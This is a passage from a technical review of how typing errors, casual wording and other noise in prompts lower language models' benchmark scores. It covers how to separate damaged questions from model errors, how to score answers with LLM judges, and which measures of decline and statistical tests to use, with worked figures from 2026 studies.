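Lost content could in principle explain a large part of the declines that Liu and colleagues measured. If a third of variants became unanswerable and the rest did no harm, the relative drop would be about a third. GPT-5.2's maths score fell by less than that with Arabic-style variants (26%), and by only 6% with typing errors at *r* = 0.7. Annotators had failed 37% of the variants at that error rate, so some of those were probably still answerable. The small drop could also have other explanations. The 37% is an average across six benchmarks, and maths problems may have survived better than most because MulTypo leaves numbers alone. The problems are also public, so the model may have seen them in training and filled in damaged words from memory.

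### Separating damaged questions from model errors

The most direct solution is to calculate the drop using only the variants that preserve the question. Liu and colleagues checked too few variants to do this, but recommend it for future work. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, did it for typed and dictated questions. They tested five open-weight models on six benchmarks, had a language model judge whether each variant preserved the original question, and recalculated the relative drop using only those that did.

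| Change to the question | Relative drop, all variants | Relative drop, preserved variants |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed by an AI dictation tool | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Casual spoken wording | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Random wrong letters | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Neighbouring-key errors | 5.0% | 4.6% |

More than a third of the apparent loss from compression came from questions where compression had changed what was being asked. Accounting for this barely changed the losses from casual wording and typing errors, which is good evidence that both really made these models less accurate.

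Filtering can introduce its own errors. As a control, Hu and colleagues moved the question ahead of its background information without changing any words. This lowered scores by 3.0% across all variants but by 23.3% across those the judge passed. Removing damaged questions should not make the drop nearly eight times larger, so the judge probably passed a small or unusual set. Researchers who filter should report how many variants remain and compare their scores with the clean scores for the same questions, because questions whose variants pass may be easier than average.

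Some researchers find almost nothing to filter out. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counted a variant as preserved if the correct answer stayed the same and the variant still contained the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked a sample of 2,400 variants with typing errors, deleted function words, split words or merged words, and found only five failures, a preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved small words that are important to the meaning. Splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can leave it unclear how two quantities relate.

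The 99.8% preservation rate is far above the 63% to 88% that Liu and colleagues found for typing errors. One reason is probably that Romanou and colleagues accepted any change that left the answer the same, while Liu and colleagues also asked whether the overall meaning was preserved. Another is probably that Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, which reads misspelled text easily and may pass a question that many people would struggle with. Three experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 hardly ever judged a variant to be damaged, most of the disagreements were probably over variants that the experts considered damaged, so a human preservation rate might be closer to 94% than 99.8%.

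A human baseline would help settle such differences. The researcher gives the variants to people who have never seen the originals and asks them to answer, or to write out what they think the question is. This is a stricter test than comparing two versions side by side, because someone who has just read "protect a child" will have no trouble with "protct a chidl". The researcher can then give the model the reader's reconstruction. If the model gets the noisy variant wrong but the reconstruction right, the variant contained enough information and the model failed to use it. If readers cannot reconstruct the question at all, the model's wrong answer is weak evidence about its tolerance for noise.

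### Measuring different kinds of noise on one scale

Typing errors and slang have no common unit, so they are hard to compare even when the question is preserved. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) ignored the settings and measured how far each variant had moved from its original.

The researchers asked six models to translate 500 passages in each of three language pairs: Czech and Ukrainian, German and English, and English and Chinese. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all of which newer models have since replaced. The researchers added errors to the instruction, such as "Translate this from English to German", but left the language names and the passage unchanged. They took four instructions from systems entered in a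 2024 translation competition and applied seven error profiles to each.

| Error profile | What the errors look like | Correlation between similarity and translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random character errors, up to an unreadable level | 0.77 |
| Phonetic | Spelling by ear: "Translejt de follouing lajn" | 0.75 |
| Lazy user | Casual register combined with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Spelling | Common misspellings and typos: "Tranzlate dhiss" | 0.49 |
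| Second-language writer | Learners' phrasing combined with misspellings | 0.44 |
| Register | Casual shorthand: "change lang English -> German" | 0.44 |
| Phrasal | Learners' phrasing: "Make this text in German from English" | 0.18 |

The spelling profile set the chance of an error at each character to one of ten rates between 0 and 0.4. Schmidtová and colleagues generated 20 versions of each instruction at every rate. The register and phrasal profiles had only two levels each. A language model wrote the text for these levels, and the researchers checked it by hand.

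The researchers measured each version's similarity to the original in two ways. One, chrF, is based on how many short runs of characters the two texts share, and the other uses a sentence-embedding model to compare their meanings. They sorted the versions into bands of similarity and, for each passage, drew an instruction at random from the band. A misspelled instruction and a casual one in the same band therefore count as equally severe, whatever settings produced them.

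A correlation of 1 would mean that translation quality falls in a perfectly straight line as the instruction moves away from the original. Zero would mean no linear relationship, and a negative correlation would mean that bigger changes tend to produce better translations. The results suggest that quality fell fairly reliably as misspellings accumulated, while learners' phrasing had no consistent effect.

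The correlations do not measure how much quality fell. If a score drops from 0.80 to 0.79 in a perfectly straight line, the correlation is 1. If it stays at 0.80 and then falls to 0.40 in the last band, the correlation is lower, though the damage is far worse. The correlations of 0.77 for uniform errors and 0.18 for phrasal ones therefore don't show that uniform errors do four times as much harm. Schmidtová and colleagues describe the lazy-user result as a faster decline per unit of error, but they would need a slope to show that.

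The profiles also cover different ranges. The uniform-error profile runs from almost no errors to unreadable instructions, while the phrasal profile has only two fairly mild levels. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation even when the underlying slope is the same, so part of the gap between spelling and phrasing may come from the experimental design.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between instructions. For spelling errors, the correlation was 0.71 with one instruction and −0.01 with another. For phrasal errors, it ranged from 0.59 to −0.67. The −0.67 means that rewording that instruction in a learner's English tended to improve the translations. The researchers suggest that the instruction was weak to begin with.

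The choice of instruction mattered more than most realistic errors. A poor instruction with perfect spelling could produce worse translations than a good one with a few mistakes. The best instruction also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini did well with an instruction divided into sections by "###" marks, but other models tended to copy parts of it into their answers. A degradation curve based on a single instruction may therefore reflect that instruction as much as the noise.

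Most of the loss came from models following instructions less well. As errors increased, models were more likely to answer in the wrong language, repeat the original passage or add remarks such as "here is your translation". The translations often stayed much the same. Automatic scoring penalises the extra text, but a person could ignore it. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, because its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

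Shorter instructions held up better, probably because the protected language names and passage gave the model most of what it needed. Models often produced valid translations even when the rest of the instruction was gibberish to a human reader ("Reaajaky fgo trormm"), so we can't assume that a model will fail on text a person can't read. Because of this design, errors were unlikely to remove essential information, so the results are a poor guide to how noise in the facts of a question affects a model.

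Schmidtová and colleagues repeated the spelling test on a second task, in which GPT-4o-mini graded translations. Its agreement with human graders about which translation systems were best fell as the instruction got noisier. The correlation averaged 0.43 but differed widely between the two grading instructions, at 0.15 for one and 0.71 for the other.

### Why equal distance is not equal damage

Measuring distance is better than comparing raw settings, but each measure has a bias. Character overlap makes a complete rewording look like a severe change even if the meaning is identical. Sentence embeddings should handle rewording better, but they come from small models that handle typing errors poorly (see the first section). A misspelled query can therefore appear far from the original because the small model represents it badly, even though a larger model might process it correctly.

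Hu and colleagues compared the share of characters changed with the resulting loss in performance. A larger share meant a larger loss, both among errors that replace a letter and among errors that leave every original letter in place, such as doubling a letter or missing a space. But the same share led to different losses in the two groups.

The harm also depends on how the errors are distributed. Making three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as making one edit in each of 50%, although the totals are similar, at 60 and 50 edits per hundred words. Readers can usually work out a word with one error from its context, but may be unable to if it has three.

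The relative harm of two kinds of noise can also vary by task. The previous section described a gap between the effects of random and keyboard-like typing errors on maths problems. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found only a small difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher who matched the two kinds of error to do equal harm on the sentence test would therefore find their effects unequal on the maths problems.

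Comparing two models on the same kind of noise is safer than comparing two kinds of noise on the same model, because both models see identical variants and any flaw in the scale affects both.

### When the top level changes the task

Sometimes the levels on a single curve aren't all comparable because the last one introduces a new kind of difficulty. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) alters 100 primary-school maths problems in seven ways, with five levels of each. Six leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrasing, typing noise, changes of format, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem impossible to answer, so the right response is to say so.

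Golsefid labelled variants by the severity they achieved instead of the severity requested, so a variant requested at level 3 counted as level 2 if the generator changed only enough text for level 2. Automatic checks also rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates, mostly to ensure that the numbers and meaning had not changed. However, each kind of alteration has its own thresholds, so a level 3 paraphrase and a level 3 typing variant may have changed by different amounts.

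With all seven kinds pooled, accuracy held up fairly well through level 4 and then collapsed at level 5:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 41% |

This looks like the "flat, then steep" shape described in the first section, but it doesn't show that the models tolerate noise up to a threshold, because the five levels of unanswerable problems are different types of problem, not increasing amounts of anything. Level 1 leaves out essential information, and levels 2 to 4 involve fabricated evidence, values that nobody can know yet and invented entities. Level 5 has an impossible premise, such as asking how many apples someone has left after starting with five and giving away eight.

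Models recognised missing information 92% to 95% of the time. On impossible premises, the first three models in the table succeeded 7% to 8% of the time; they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model overall, succeeded 47% of the time. If Golsefid had numbered the five types in the opposite order, the impossible premises would have lowered the scores at level 1 instead of level 5.

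The results look very different when each alteration is reported separately. Golsefid defines a collapse as accuracy below 80% of a model's clean score. Paraphrasing did not cause a collapse in any model at any level. Typing noise caused one only in Phi-4-mini, starting at level 2. Level 5 includes both impossible premises and the most forceful conflicting instructions, neither of which has much to do with how well someone writes. The premises probably don't account for the entire fall at that level, because the conflicting instructions caused o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to collapse.

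Scales for slang and jargon can have the same fault. Suppose the first two levels of a medical jargon scale use abbreviations with one common meaning, and the third uses "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). The first two levels test whether the model knows the abbreviations, while the third tests whether it can guess which illness the writer meant. A drop at the third level would not mean the model had reached its limit for jargon.

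### Short queries and long ones

The same change can also be mild for one query and severe for another. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that altering one word hurts a short query more than a long one. One word is about 17% of a six-word query but less than 6% of an 18-word query. Longer queries also tend to repeat or reinforce their main point, so other words can make up for a damaged one.

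Li and colleagues tested models that find documents by comparing their embeddings with the query's. Paraphrasing the queries lowered the quality of the results by 13% to 20% on a collection of web searches averaging 6.0 words, but by only about 3% on a collection of questions averaging 17.6 words. The drop on a third collection, with queries averaging 9.2 words, was in between. Li and colleagues say that query length may partly explain this pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because the collections also differ in subject and difficulty, and paraphrasing can change many words at once.

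Short queries are sometimes less vulnerable than long ones. Removing common words such as "the" and "in" lowered results on the six-word searches by just 3% to 10%, but hurt some models more on the longer questions. Short searches are often little more than keywords, so they have fewer common words to remove.

Setting a rate instead of a fixed number of errors only partly solves the problem. At *r* = 0.1, MulTypo's rounding gives a six-word query and a 14-word query one error each, and a four-word query none. A benchmark's average severity can therefore be 0.1 even though few of its questions are at that level.

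Length can also change with severity. In the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark, a medical test, the noisier texts are longer, so a fall in the score could come from the noise, the extra text or both. Researchers can check by plotting separate curves for short and long queries, or by adding harmless text to the clean queries until they are as long as the noisy ones.

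## Scoring the answers and calculating the decline

To turn a set of variants into a degradation curve, researchers score the model's answers and then summarise how the scores change with severity. Both steps affect the result. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 points on one benchmark and less than one point on another at a typing-error rate of 0.7.

### Marking the answers

The simplest method is exact match, which compares the model's answer with a stored correct one. Liu and colleagues used it for MMLU, where the answer is a letter, and for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems where the answer is a number.

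Exact-match scoring involves little judgment, but a program first has to find the answer in the model's reply. Liu and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens on these benchmarks and marked a reply wrong if the program couldn't interpret it. A model that first works out what a misspelled question means could reach this limit before it gives the number, and its reply would be counted as a maths error. Researchers can check for this by reporting the share of unreadable replies at each severity level.

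With multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Tran (2026) scores answers this way in *perturber*, a software library for altering text. Tran alters only the question, so damage to the options can't cause a wrong answer.

Some tasks have many acceptable answers but clear requirements, such as "reply in under 100 words" or "include the word 'garden'". A program can check these requirements directly. IFEval, a benchmark of this kind, counts a reply as successful only if it meets every requirement. If a typing error changes "garden" to "gaden" in the variant and the model follows the instruction as written, a program looking for "garden" will fail the reply.

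When neither method works, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on benchmarks scored by exact match, rule checks and LLM judges.

| Benchmark | Scoring method | Clean score | Score at *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Program checks every requirement | 78.4% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K | Exact match on the final number | 96.8% | 91.0% |
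| MT-Bench | LLM judge gives 0 to 5 points | 4.40 | 4.18 |
| AlpacaFarm | LLM judge compares the reply with a fixed reference reply | 92.2% | 91.4% |

The benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their scoring, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from each. But Liu and colleagues suggest that IFEval is sensitive to typing errors partly because the errors alter the words its checks depend on. AlpacaFarm probably understates the decline, because GPT-5.2 beats the reference reply so often that its answers could get noticeably worse and still win.

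### What an LLM judge should see

A judge should grade the answer against the clean query, even though the model saw only the variant. Suppose the variant is "Can I take ibuprofen with hyprtension?" and the model reads the misspelled word as hypotension (low blood pressure). A judge that sees the same variant may make the same mistake and give the answer full marks. A judge could also misread a variant that the model understood and mark a good answer as wrong. In both cases, the judge's misreading affects the curve.

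*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives indirect evidence that what a judge sees matters. It varied the information shown to judges while keeping the answers the same. On a test of spotting unsupported claims, where guessing scores 0.5, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source document and the worst scored 0.775 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing information. In another test, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%.

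Kumar and colleagues found that when a judge was checking answers against retrieved documents, adding the user's question did not help it find errors. They did not compare clean queries with noisy ones, but their finding suggests that the clean query matters most when the question determines what counts as a good answer. Adding a correct answer for comparison helped on questions with a single answer but was harmful for news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable.

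One exception is a reply that asks the user to clarify. A judge that sees only the clean query will rate this as unnecessary, although it may be the best response to an ambiguous variant. Researchers can count such replies separately.

Even a well-informed judge can be biased in a way that changes the curve. Liu and colleagues had people grade a sample of MT-Bench replies. The judge's scores averaged 0.37 points above the human scores when the query was clean, and 0.32 below when it had typing errors. If those gaps were accurate, the judge would add about 0.7 points to the measured drop. The four models' drops at *r* = 0.7 were only 0.22 to 0.52, so the judge could account for all of them. The sample had 24 replies per condition, from different questions, so the true bias may be much smaller. Across all the conditions the average gap was zero, so a single overall comparison with human graders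 would have missed the problem.

### When the judged text is noisy

The text a judge grades can also contain noise, as in the stereotype test by Ryu and colleagues from the first section. Each passage responds to a question about two named people, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. A neutral verdict means the passage points to neither person. The table counts the verdicts that changed in each direction.

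| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

These counts cover 3,822 passages with typing errors at level 0.3. Nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's changes were from "not biased" to "biased", which raised the share of passages it judged biased from 44.7% to about 51%. Random mistakes in both directions would roughly cancel out, but a larger sample would not correct this one-sided error. GPT-5.4's changes were close to balanced, so a stronger judge largely avoids the problem.

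Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict, but a single readable fragment can trigger a biased one. They didn't check whether the judge chose the person the stereotype targets, so "biased" means only that it chose someone instead of staying neutral. When typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation were combined, the four judges switched from neutral to biased verdicts 102 times on passages about religion and 39 times on passages about gender.

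Models usually reply in clean prose even when the query is messy, so this distortion mainly affects judges that grade people's writing. It could also affect a degradation curve if the model copies the user's slang or misspellings into its answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers a way to test a judge for such problems in advance. It rewrites answers without changing their meaning to check that the judge's score stays the same, and makes other changes that should alter the verdict.

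### Measures of decline

After scoring every answer, researchers can summarise the decline in several ways. Below, *S* is the score at severity *r*, and a bar over a letter marks its average across severity levels.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute drop | clean score − *S* |
| Relative drop | (clean score − *S*) ÷ clean score |
| Fitted slope | Σ(*r* − *r̄*)(*S* − *S̄*) ÷ Σ(*r* − *r̄*)² |
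| Area under the curve | sum, over neighbouring levels, of (difference in severity) × (average of the two scores) |
| Flip rate | questions whose answer changes ÷ all questions |
| Worst-case score | questions answered correctly in every version ÷ all questions |

The fitted slope is the slope of the straight line that minimises the squared errors between the line and the scores. Dividing the area by the range of severity gives the average score over that range, which is easier to read. Some researchers plot the relative drop instead of the score and take the area under that curve, so a larger area means a worse model. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) uses this version. The next section explains the interaction score, which applies to two kinds of noise together.

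The four models Liu and colleagues tested on GSM8K show how much the choice of measure matters. The first four rows give their scores for typing errors alone, and the remaining rows are calculated from those scores.

| | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score (%) | 96.8 | 95.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 |
| Score at *r* = 0.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| Score at *r* = 0.4 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
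| Score at *r* = 0.7 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Absolute drop at 0.7 (points) | 5.8 | 6.6 | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| Relative drop at 0.7 | 6.0% | 6.9% | 21.9% | 24.4% |
| Fitted slope (points per unit of *r*) | −7.7 | −9.0 | −26.8 | −25.8 |
| Average score from 0 to 0.7 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 68.8 |
| Errors at 0.7 compared with clean | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Fall in log-odds at 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 0.88 |

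Qwen loses the most points, but only 0.3 more than LLaMA, a difference too small to be meaningful. LLaMA has the largest relative decline because it loses nearly as many points from a lower starting score. The two larger models look far more robust by either measure.

Measured in log-odds instead, LLaMA's decline is the smallest and GPT-5.2's is close to Qwen's. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share correct. GPT-5.2's odds fall from about 30 to about 10, a factor of 3, and LLaMA's fall from 3.3 to 1.4, a factor of 2.4.

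These results don't conflict. GPT-5.2 still makes far fewer errors than the other models at every level, but someone used to trusting it would find errors almost three times as common as before.

### Testing the slope

A curve can slope downwards by chance, especially if there are few questions at each level. Khomiakov and Frellsen, in *Noise-Response Calibration*, test for this by fitting the line

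score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × severity + error

Here *b*₀ is the line's estimate of the clean score, *b*₁ is the slope, and the error covers everything the line fails to explain. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model several times at each severity level and keep each run's score separate. Khomiakov and Frellsen used five runs.
2. Fit the line to all the scores.
3. Divide *b*₁ by its standard error to get *t*. The standard error is larger when the scores lie further from the line.
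4. Conclude that there is a decline if *t* is below the cut-off for a 5% false-positive rate. The cut-off comes from Student's *t* distribution with *N* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *N* is the total number of scores.

The test is one-sided because only a slope *b*₁ below zero indicates a decline. GPT-5.2's four GSM8K scores give a slope of −7.7 with a standard error of about 1.1, so *t* is about −6.9. This is well below the cut-off of −2.92 for four scores, so the decline is statistically significant even though it is small.

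A significant result shows only that there is a downward trend. With enough data, even a slope too small to matter will be statistically significant. A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is robust, since there may have been too few runs to detect a decline.

Khomiakov and Frellsen used the test to evaluate the judge itself. They argue that a judge's accuracy should fall when its input gets worse, because a judge that does equally well on corrupted data may not be using the data properly. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks that used tables of numbers.

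The four text slopes ranged from −0.21 for IMDB (film reviews) to −0.42 for SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews). Severity runs from 0 to 1, so these slopes mean a loss of 21 to 42 points between the lowest and highest severity. The researchers suggest that scores fell least on IMDB because it has only two labels, so guessing alone gets 50%. This can't be the full explanation, because SST-2 also has two labels and its scores fell the most. IMDB reviews are much longer, so they probably contain enough other clues to make up for the damaged words.

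### What a straight line hides

The GSM8K scores don't fall by the same number of points with each extra unit of noise, as a straight line would require. Qwen lost about 2 points per 0.1 increase in *r* between 0 and 0.4, and 3.6 points per 0.1 between 0.4 and 0.7. The fitted slope of 2.7 points per 0.1 therefore overstates the decline in the first range and understates it in the second.

GPT-5.2 declined most steeply at the start, losing 1.3 points in the first 0.1 and then an average of 0.4 points per 0.1 up to 0.4. The fitted line predicts a loss of only 0.8 points in the first 0.1. The line is therefore least useful for GPT-5.2 in the range where most real queries probably fall. Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge that their test can miss nonlinear declines.

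Another option is to fit a curve. Tao and colleagues used

score ÷ clean score = *A* × e^(−*kr*) + (1 − *A*)

where *k* is the decay rate and 1 − *A* is the share of the score that noise never removes. For their sentence-embedding models *A* was about 1, so *k* alone described the decline. It was 1.41 to 1.57 when they deleted words and 5.68 to 8.70 when they replaced characters.

If *k* is 7, a model keeps about 50% of its clean score at *r* = 0.1 and 3% at *r* = 0.5. A straight line between the clean score and the score at *r* = 0.5 would give 81% at *r* = 0.1, missing most of the early decline. But an exponential curve assumes that the score falls fastest at the start, so it would fit Qwen's GSM8K scores badly. With only three or four levels, reporting each score is safer than relying on any single fitted number.

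### Ceilings and floors

Scores can't go above 100%, and they seldom fall far below the score from guessing. Both limits can make a sensitive model look robust.

A model that already scores near the minimum can't fall much further. Yadav and colleagues compared LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model from the previous section, on general-knowledge questions under 32 kinds and levels of noise. LLaDA's average relative drop was 32% and LLaMA's was 41%. But LLaDA's score fell from 18.5% to 12.8%, while LLaMA's fell from 54.5% to 32.3%, so LLaMA still answered more than twice as many noisy questions correctly. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise reading the relative drop together with the actual scores.

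Guessing makes this worse on multiple-choice tests. If a model's score falls from 45% to 35% on questions with four options, the relative drop is 22%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing has fallen from 20 points to 10, a loss of half. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the guessing score from the clean score before dividing:

drop above chance = (clean score − *S*) ÷ (clean score − guessing score)

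When questions are so easy that a model gets nearly all of them right, its score can hide its sensitivity to noise. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French questions, measured the gap between the probabilities of each model's two most likely answers. When noise turned a right answer into a wrong one, the gap had usually been small already. If a model has a wide gap on most questions, noise can therefore shift its probabilities considerably without changing its right answers. GPT-5.2's small drop on GSM8K may partly reflect how easy the problems are for it, so a harder set could produce a steeper curve.

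Log-odds compensate for the ceiling by giving more weight to changes near 100%, but this also magnifies the effect of small faults in the benchmark. Suppose 1% of the GSM8K questions have a wrong stored answer, so every model fails them. Removing those questions would increase GPT-5.2's fall in log-odds from 1.10 to 1.35, but Qwen's only from 1.16 to 1.21. GPT-5.2 would then have the largest decline of the four models. Log-odds are therefore a poor basis for ranking models whose scores are close to 100%.

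The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many more wrong answers will users get per hundred queries? | Absolute drop |
| What share of its clean performance does the model lose? | Relative drop, or drop above chance for multiple choice |
| How much more common do errors become? | Ratio of error rates, or change in log-odds |
| How good are the answers over a whole range of noise? | Area under the curve, as an average score |
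| Will rewording a question change the answer? | Flip rate |
| Can users rely on the model however they word a question? | Worst-case score |

For someone choosing a model, the score at a realistic noise level is usually more useful than any measure of decline. LLaMA's smaller fall in log-odds is no reason to prefer it to GPT-5.2.

### Flips and worst cases

An average score can stay the same while many of the answers change. In terms of individual questions,

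absolute drop = share that go from right to wrong − share that go from wrong to right

Tran found an extreme case by replacing words in science questions with words that people often confuse with them. Each model's average score hardly changed, but around fifty of its answers did, so the average alone would make the replacements seem harmless.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that flip rates and drops can also rank models differently. One kind of prompt change altered about 19.5% of answers for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8, because more of Qwen's changed answers went from one wrong answer to another. Such changes don't affect accuracy, but they matter to a user who gets different advice after rewording a question.

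The flip rate depends partly on accuracy. If a question has one correct answer, the model's answer can change only if it is wrong at least once. A model with error rates of 5% on clean queries and 7% on variants can therefore change at most 12% of its answers, the sum of the two rates. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a similar limit for tests that reorder the options of multiple-choice questions.

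The same paper found that reordering the options changed one commercial model's answers about as often as asking the identical question again. Models often choose their words partly at random, so some flips have nothing to do with the wording of the query. The solution is to run the clean queries twice and subtract:

flips due to noise = flip rate between clean query and variant − flip rate between two clean runs

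The subtraction is approximate because noise and chance can both change the same answer. But without the second clean run, we couldn't estimate how much of a 10% flip rate was due to noise rather than chance.

The worst-case score needs the same precaution because it falls as researchers add variants. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it has about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, even if the wording never changes. Researchers should therefore compare a worst-case score over ten variants with one over ten runs of the clean query.

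The worst-case score also can't be calculated from the average scores. On GSM8K, GPT-5.2's error rates at the four levels were 3.2%, 4.5%, 5.7% and 9.0%. If the questions it failed at lower levels were all among those it failed at the highest, its worst-case score would be 91.0%. If it failed different questions at every level, the score would be 77.6%. Readers can calculate the exact score only if researchers publish the results for each question.

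### Reducing the uncertainty

If Liu and colleagues ran their test again, the results would differ slightly. A new set of questions would differ in difficulty, the generator would alter different words, and the models might answer differently. Researchers can also separate question difficulty from sensitivity to wording, a method used in a later section to compare models.

The easiest way to estimate the decline more precisely is to use the same questions for the clean queries and the variants, and analyse the difference in score for each question. A hard question is usually hard in both versions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for testing two models, and it works equally well for testing one model on two versions of a query.

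Averaging over repeated runs also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold was 11 points with separate calculations for each model, 8 when the models were compared problem by problem (pairing), and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many runs.

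Generating a new variant for each run is better than repeating the same one, because it averages out the choice of damaged words as well as the randomness in the answers. Ryu and colleagues repeated one of their tests with four random draws of the noise, and Llama-3.1-8B's count of neutral-to-biased changes ranged from 253 to 288. The clean query needs repeated runs too, because every drop on a curve is measured from the same clean score, and one lucky clean run makes the drop look larger at every noise level.

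Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word makes its answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce uncertainty. A model with a 51% chance of answering a question correctly would then always get it right, and a slight change that lowered the chance to 49% would make it always get it wrong.

Ten variants of each of 500 questions produce 5,000 answers, but these give less information than answers to 5,000 different questions. Researchers should average the scores for each question first, or use clustered standard errors, which allow for answers that tend to be right or wrong together. In one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

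Ryu and colleagues had a similar problem because their 3,822 passages came from only 42 questions with different names inserted. When they counted by question, Llama-3.1-8B changed from neutral to biased more often than the reverse on 41 of the 42 and equally often on the other, so the result was not due to a few unusual questions. When questions come from several datasets of unequal size, mixed-effects models can account for differences in difficulty between datasets. Li and colleagues used these models to compare search models across 30 datasets.

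### How many questions a two-point drop needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two sets of scores. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

questions needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference ÷ (size of the difference)²

In Miller's example, which assumes a variance of 1/9, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Detecting a two-point difference under the same assumption takes about 2,180.

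When answers are scored right or wrong, the variance of the per-question difference between the clean query and its variant depends on how many scores change. If *b* is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and *c* is the share that go from wrong to right, the variance is *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)². All the rows below have the same two-point drop.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
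|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | about 385 |
| 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| 5% | 3% | about 1,560 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,520 |

A small pilot test can provide estimates of *b* and *c*. If there is no pilot, Wang's rule of thumb puts the variance at roughly accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which means about 3,100 questions at 80% accuracy. The rule comes from comparisons between different models. A single model's answers to two wordings probably agree more often, so the rule is likely to overestimate the number of questions needed. Using different questions for the clean queries and the variants would take about 6,500 for each.

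Many tests are too small to detect small declines reliably. Yadav and colleagues used 200 questions for each condition. If 8% of questions change between right and wrong, a test of that size can reliably detect only drops of about 5.6 points or more. This limit applies to the individual points on their curves, but their averages over 32 conditions and three random seeds are more precise.

Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. Four models, five kinds of noise and three levels of each make 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant at the 5% level even if noise had no effect. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can correct for multiple comparisons, compute clustered standard errors and calculate the number of questions needed.

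Detecting a drop takes the most questions at low severity levels, which are closest to how people really type. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, enough to detect a drop of about 2.2 points if 8% of answers change between right and wrong. At *r* = 0.1, the four models' drops were between 1.3 and 2.7 points. If Qwen's decline is steady over that range, an error rate of 0.02 would lower its score by about 0.4 points. Even if only 2% of answers changed, detecting that drop would take nearly 10,000 questions.

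## Grammatical errors and non-native phrasing

Estimates of how much bad grammar lowers a language model's performance range from almost nothing to more than 40 points out of 100. The largest losses occur when software rewrites questions to imitate learners' English, and the smallest when sentences are lightly edited or non-native speakers write the prompts themselves. Most of the gap probably comes from what the rewriting does to the questions rather than from models having great difficulty with grammar.

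### Four versions of every question

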